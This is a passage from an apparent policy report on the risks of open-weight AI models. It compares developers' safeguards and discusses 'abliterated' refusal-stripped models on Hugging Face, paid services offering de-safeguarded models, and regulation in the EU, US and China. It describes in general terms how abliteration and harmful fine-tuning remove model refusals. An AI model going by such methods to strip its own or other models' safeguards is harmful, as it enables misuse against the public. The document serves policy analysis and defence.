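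The weak cybersecurity scores of August 2025 are a poor guide to what open-weight models can do now. In September 2026, Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found that it wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. Anthropic's tests differ too much from OpenAI's for a direct comparison. OpenAI expected that even small open models might eventually reach High capability, and wrote that safe releases would then need new methods, including ways to prevent harmful fine-tuning.

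### What the largest developers do

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, compared eight developers when GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were current. "Frontier" in the table means the institute counted the model among the developer's most advanced at the time.

| Developer | Weights it had released | Fine-tuning it offered for closed models |
|---|---|---|
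| Anthropic | None | Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss (not frontier) | Three GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini |
| Google DeepMind | Gemma (not frontier) | Several Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick (frontier) | None listed |
| xAI | Grok 1 (not frontier) | None listed |
| DeepSeek | Its frontier models, including R1 | None listed |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6 (frontier) | None listed |
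| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen3 family (not frontier) | None listed |

Each of the seven developers that had released weights is listed as having "No tamper-resistant safeguards". The institute noted safety measures for Anthropic's and Google's fine-tuning services but gave no details showing how well they work. All three companies that sold fine-tuning kept their frontier weights private, and Anthropic offered customers only an older, smaller model for fine-tuning. OpenAI is now closing its self-serve fine-tuning, so customers who want to train a model may increasingly turn to open weights, where no provider has to constrain the training run.

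Bengio and colleagues are more encouraging, writing that major developers are adopting tamper-resistance techniques and citing gpt-oss as their example. The two sources appear to differ over what counts as tamper resistance. OpenAI filtered the pretraining data, which Bengio's team count as one such technique, but nobody has reported that it used anything like TAR or SEAM. The institute's harsher description seems more accurate in practice, since reducing the biology data seems to have changed the model very little.

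### Modified models on hosting platforms

People who want a model without refusals can usually download one instead of removing the refusals themselves. WYSU (2026), a US public radio station, reported in May that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliteration edits the weights to remove the model's ability to refuse, much like the attack that got past SEAM without harmful fine-tuning. In July, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". An earlier study, *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, examined 8,608 repositories.

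These counts use different definitions, and one model can appear many times in different file formats, so they are a poor guide to how many distinct models exist or how many people use them. Some of the models also perform worse than the originals. CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at the US military academy at West Point, notes that stripping refusals can measurably reduce a model's performance, though the effect at frontier scale is uncertain. The damage isn't always large enough to matter. Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's restrictions and found that the model then complied with every harmful request in one set of tests.

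Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. A model that has only been changed to stop refusing requests doesn't clearly break that rule, since its maker may have had none of those purposes. In early October 2026 the platform removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. But Stokel-Walker found other models with similar descriptions still available in November, and Hugging Face did not answer questions about the difference in treatment.

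People disagree about whether it should remove more of them. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's refusals themselves, but thinks that distributing such models to everyone obviously adds to the risk. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, objects that a model without them just answers questions and that most of its uses need not be harmful. Andrew Arditi, one of the researchers whose work led to abliteration, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

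Bengio and colleagues call removing a model from a major platform a significant barrier to many casual users, though motivated users can find a copy elsewhere. Copies can also move quickly, as 404 Media documented. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models that imitate real people, after pressure from payment processors. Its users organized an archive and uploaded the models to Hugging Face, where 404 Media found about 5,000 of them.

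A company can also offer a model with safeguards removed as a service. Gizmodo reported in September 2026 on Abliteration, a Palo Alto start-up that sells API access to a version of GLM-5.3 without many of its safeguards. Its models still won't produce text about child sexual abuse or self-harm, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). Another company developed GLM-5.3, but Abliteration runs the servers, so it could apply every provider-side safeguard in the table if it chose to or if a law required it. Nobody else can apply those safeguards when a person runs the same weights at home.

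Many people run open models on their own servers. In *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, Vicens reported for Reuters in January 2026 that researchers had found thousands of such servers reachable over the internet, with guardrails removed in hundreds of cases. The researchers warned that criminals could take over these servers and use them for spam, phishing or disinformation. An operator who removes the guardrails, even without harmful intent, also removes them for any intruder.

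### What the rules ask of open-weight developers

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act sets legal duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to meet them. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the code advises developers of both open and closed models to take core technical safety measures before release. Because developers can't easily monitor an open model after release, the code puts more emphasis for open models on safeguards built in beforehand, clear documentation, and telling companies that build on the model about its risks.

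Signatories of the code also agree to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. Bengio and colleagues list OpenAI, Google and Mistral among the signatories, and all three release some weights. Incidents are easier to track and report for a closed model, because the provider can see suspicious use on its own servers, whereas an open-weight developer has to wait for somebody to tell it.

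The Act's strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that this threshold misses much of the danger in modified models. Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification is significant, but a small one can remove the model's safeguards. The $50 fine-tuning run on a Deep Ignorance model, for example, used about a millionth of the Act's computing threshold. A rule that covered changes this small would also cover a vast number of harmless fine-tuning runs.

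The United States has no comparable law. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration's new voluntary safety review apparently excludes open models, both Chinese ones that US companies use widely and American ones from developers such as Meta. 商傳媒 reported the same exclusion in September and added that no federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models. A closed model can therefore go through a review before release while an open model of similar ability does not, even though the closed model's developer could still withdraw it later.

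China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover both open and closed models. According to Özcan and colleagues, they deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing for dangerous abilities. Private licences do little to make up for this. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes.

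### Restrict releases or make them safer?

Few people who worry about open weights want to abolish them. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most universities, small companies and poorer countries can only build on someone else's. With open weights, they can adapt a model to a minority language, or run it on their own machines without sending private data abroad. Outside researchers can also use open weights to find flaws, but some of what they learn can help people attack closed models, because similar closed models sometimes have the same weaknesses.

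Bengio and colleagues wrote their report as a review of evidence commissioned by governments, so they make no specific policy recommendations. They do say that developers should not release open-weight models without evaluating the risks, taking into account that someone may remove the safeguards. They also say it is unclear who should be accountable when a third party modifies a model to cause harm.

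*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats safeguards for open weights mainly as unfinished research and sets out 16 problems, covering training data, tamper-resistant training, tests that include tampering, gradual release, and methods for tracing where models spread. Casper's team accepts that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so technical work can at most make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome. Of the proposals, gradual release changes control most directly. A developer first offers the model through an API, where it can monitor use and still make changes, and publishes the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. The trial can reveal unexpected uses, but API customers can't try everything that people will later do with the weights.

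Özcan and colleagues propose making gradual release a general policy with tiers of openness. The most capable models would move to a more open tier only when credible evidence shows that their developers can manage the risks. They object mainly that each company now sets its own standard, so one can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Meta, for example, published Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

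This approach depends on evidence of the kind OpenAI produced for gpt-oss, and few other developers have the staff or computing power to produce it. It also needs wide participation, because if one country keeps a model in a restricted tier, that delays misuse only until a developer elsewhere releases an equally capable one. Bengio's team estimated that closed models led open ones by less than a year. For a dangerous capability, even a few months may be valuable, because defenders can use the time to repair software or prepare other protections.

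Gomes thinks restricting open weights can make matters worse. He points out that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's capacity in large AI computing clusters. If governments restrict open weights without offering a supervised alternative, he expects people elsewhere to turn to informal channels or to suppliers outside Western rules, where nobody can audit what they do. He adds that restriction does not address the underlying weakness, because Qi's team removed a closed model's safeguards too, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service.

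The evidence for displacement is indirect. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips, and a survey in which 69% of organizations suspected or had evidence that staff were using forbidden AI tools. Both show that people evade restrictions, but neither measures what happens when a developer withholds weights. Gomes also doesn't estimate how much misuse a restriction prevents, which has to be weighed against the evasion. The comparison with fine-tuning services leaves out a difference in control, since OpenAI can add checks to its service or close it.

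Gomes would rather keep weights open and supervise the chips that run them. Chips could keep verifiable records of training runs and block large jobs that lack approval. An international body loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee the system. This would restore some control over training after the weights are released. But the chips people already own don't work this way, as he acknowledges, and small jobs would be hard to catch. A limit low enough to stop a ten-hour run on a single chip would also stop much ordinary research.

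He also proposes making companies that deploy modified models legally liable for harm, which the EU's revised product liability rules could support. Liability would work against a business like Abliteration, which has customers and an address, but it would do much less to stop an anonymous uploader or someone who downloads a model stripped of its safeguards and uses it in private.
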